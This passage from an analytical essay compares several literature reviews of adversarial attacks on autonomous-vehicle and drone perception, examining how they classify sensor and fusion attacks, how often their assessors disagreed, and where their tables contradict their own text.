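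The first review's ten papers can also be sorted by the part under attack. Six describe attacks on a camera or a lidar alone: *SlowTrack*, *Rolling Colors*, the hidden stop signs, the projected phantoms, the laser injection and a roadside object that lidar mistakes for a car. A seventh, by Guo and colleagues (2023), uses a patch on the back of a truck to fool an adaptive cruise control model. Only the cone clearly fools two kinds of sensor at once.

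Two papers arguably count as multi-sensor fusion. One concerns malware that the reviewers say disturbs the outputs of detection, tracking and sensor fusion. The other concerns cars that share lidar data. The reviewers define multi-sensor fusion as combining different types of sensor, so shared lidar data alone wouldn't qualify. Recoding therefore leaves one to three of the 21 papers in this category (5% to 14%), which is close to the 15% in the other review.

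The gap comes mostly from coding the vehicle in one review and the attack in the other. Khan and colleagues label attacks by the component under attack, regardless of the stage at which the attacker interferes. They place only six studies at the fusion stage but label seven as fusion attacks. One of the seven, by Cheng and colleagues (2024), changes only the camera's input but counts as a fusion attack because the target is a fusion network.

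Their definition of the fusion stage also changes. In one place, a late-fusion attack alters outputs after fusion, while in another it exploits inconsistencies after the system has processed each sensor separately. The cone fits neither description because both detectors miss it.

This dispute affects what a designer should conclude about fusion. Few people have tested it, since only one to three attacks had to deal with it, and that is too little evidence to conclude that fusion offers little protection.

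### Which drones count

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include any autonomous vehicle because they want to see which kinds researchers have neglected. Khan and colleagues exclude drones. They argue that road vehicles travel fast in mixed traffic with people on board and use a fairly standard set of cameras, lidar and radar, whereas drones often have simpler perception that relies on inertial sensors, satellite positioning or optical flow. Shrestha and colleagues focus on drones, but as platforms for observing the ground.

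The other two reviews cover driving but include drone experiments. Chi and colleagues classify *DoubleStar*, the attack with two bright lights, under camera-based depth estimation, and cite as evidence a DJI drone that misjudged distances. Deng and colleagues list two drone attacks among attacks on driving systems. One uses sound to disturb a gyroscope until the drone falls, and the other changes how the ground looks to mislead a drone that navigates by optical flow.

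Cars also have stereo cameras, so the light attack is relevant to them. The gyroscope attack applies less well to cars. A false tilt reading can bring down a drone, which needs that reading to stay in the air, but a car doesn't need it to stay upright.

The word "drone" can also refer to the attacker's equipment. Khan and colleagues exclude drones as victims but include a column for drones as an attack medium, because hovering drones can confuse a car's lidar. In the "kidnapping" experiment, both the attacker and the victim were drones. A search for "drone" across these tables would return victims, tools and observation platforms together.

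Much of the disagreement is about terminology, but one conclusion depends on the inclusion rules. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found only three drone papers and conclude that researchers have focused on cars and, to a lesser extent, drones. Their rules exclude attacks on gyroscopes, which involve no neural network, and attacks that hide objects from aerial detectors, which cause no flight failure. *DoubleStar*, which made a real drone brake and drift, isn't among the 21 papers either. Because the rules are so strict, the count of three is little guide to how much attention drones have had.

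### Contact or sensor first

The schemes differ in how they first divide attacks. Khan and colleagues start with the sensor because they want to show how attacks spread from single sensors to sensor fusion. Shrestha and colleagues start with whether the attacker has to reach the target, which separates contact attacks from non-contact ones.

Chi and colleagues first divide attacks by whether the attacker acts on the victim vehicle or on its environment. This classifies some attacks differently from the aerial scheme's similar distinction between contact and non-contact attacks. A laser shone into a car's camera acts on the victim vehicle without touching it. Chi and colleagues describe such interaction with sensors as "direct contact", but the aerial scheme classes the laser as a non-contact attack. A sticker on a road sign is a contact attack in the aerial scheme but an environmental one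 in theirs.

Mixed attacks are hard to place in any scheme's first division. One example is a sticker that fools sign recognition only while sound is shaking the camera. Chi and colleagues classify it as an environment attack because the attacker changes the surroundings, although they note that the sound acts on the sensor.

Their eight attack forms also show why classifying attacks by medium alone is too coarse. They rate each form on feasibility, visibility, flexibility and expense, and they rate "optical methods" as both cheap and expensive. The category includes laser pointers under $100 and lidar-spoofing equipment over $1,000. A laser pointer can't create a false car in a point cloud, so the attack form is not very informative unless the target sensor is also named.

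The order of the branches changes how a reader finds an attack but not what is known about it. In a table with a column for each property, a security engineer could start with the sensor, and someone planning guards for a car park could start with contact. The order matters much only in a tree that gives each attack a single place, because the cone targets both camera and lidar and would have to go under one of them or under a third branch for both.

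### How often assessors disagreed

Members of the same team can also disagree about how to apply some of these categories. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that, of the 228 cells in their shared spreadsheet, about 20 (9%) had major disagreements, in which assessors chose different categories, and about 80 (35%) had minor ones, over how to word a category. The team settled around eight disagreements at each of 12 meetings.

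The review has 21 papers and 12 categories, which makes 252 cells, but the count of 228 cells matches only 19 papers. The reviewers don't explain the difference. They may have counted the disagreements before adding the last two papers, or 24 cells may have been empty at the time, although the published tables have entries for all 21 papers. The rate of major disagreements would be 8% if none of the 24 missing cells had one, and 17% if all of them did.

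The reviewers initially disagreed most about the attacker's knowledge, followed by the specificity of the attack or error, and the attacked target. If all 20 major disagreements fell in these three categories, the disagreement rate for them would be 35% across 19 papers, higher than the overall rate. The reviewers blame unclear definitions and missing information in the papers. They often had to infer the assumed attacker from a description of the algorithm.

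Agreement in the easier categories proves little, because much of it could be chance. If 19 of the 21 papers described evasion and two described poisoning, two assessors who assigned those labels at random in the same proportions would still agree about 83% of the time. A chance-corrected figure for each category would be more informative, but the reviewers don't give one.

Even so, they have published more about reliability than Khan and colleagues, Chi and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues, who give no rate of disagreement. The six shared papers provide a rough substitute. Two teams, each following its own rules, disagreed about whether three of the six involved fusion. Disagreement between published schemes can thus be much greater than disagreement between colleagues who meet every week.

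### Entries that conflict within one review

Despite the reviewers' meetings, some inconsistencies remain in the classification by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues. They sort attackers into outsiders, who change the surroundings or interfere with a sensor, and insiders, who alter a network's input or training data directly. They list the stop-sign study by Wang, Luo and colleagues among the insider attacks, but their own table describes the attacker as attaching patches to stop signs and pedestrians' shirts, which an outsider can do. They also leave the cruise-control paper by Guo and colleagues out of every group. Counting both papers as outsider attacks would raise that total from 12 papers to 14 and strengthen the reviewers' point that most attacks need no access to the vehicle's software.

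Khan and colleagues define 20 attack methods, but their table assigns only 19 of them. Method 1, which the text describes as putting adversarial stickers on signs, is missing from the table, and the table lists sticker attacks on signs as method 4.

The reviewers use methods 10 and 18 as their example of how they keep similar attacks apart. In the text, method 10 is electromagnetic interference with a lidar and method 18 is laser spoofing. But the table lists two electromagnetic interference attacks under number 18, and the only entry under number 10 is an attack that slows down lidar processing. A test engineer who chose one attack from each number would probably run a laser test and a latency test, and miss electromagnetic interference.

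The text classifies a 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues on attacking cameras, lidar and radar under methods 1, 14 and 20, as an example of a paper that counts under several methods, but the table lists it only under method 12.

These slips undermine Khan and colleagues' finding that method 2 is the most frequent technique against cameras. Four papers have that number, but they classify one of the four as a lidar attack. The other three, including the cone paper, only tie method 2 with methods 3, 4 and 9. Their finding that method 18 is the most common against lidar holds, with eight papers, if "method 18" means false signals of either kind and not lasers alone.

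The table of methods also leaves out three of the 48 papers, including the one on the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues. All three are among the review's only seven papers on fusion attacks, so the table covers fusion least completely, even though the reviewers' central argument is that fusion needs more attention.
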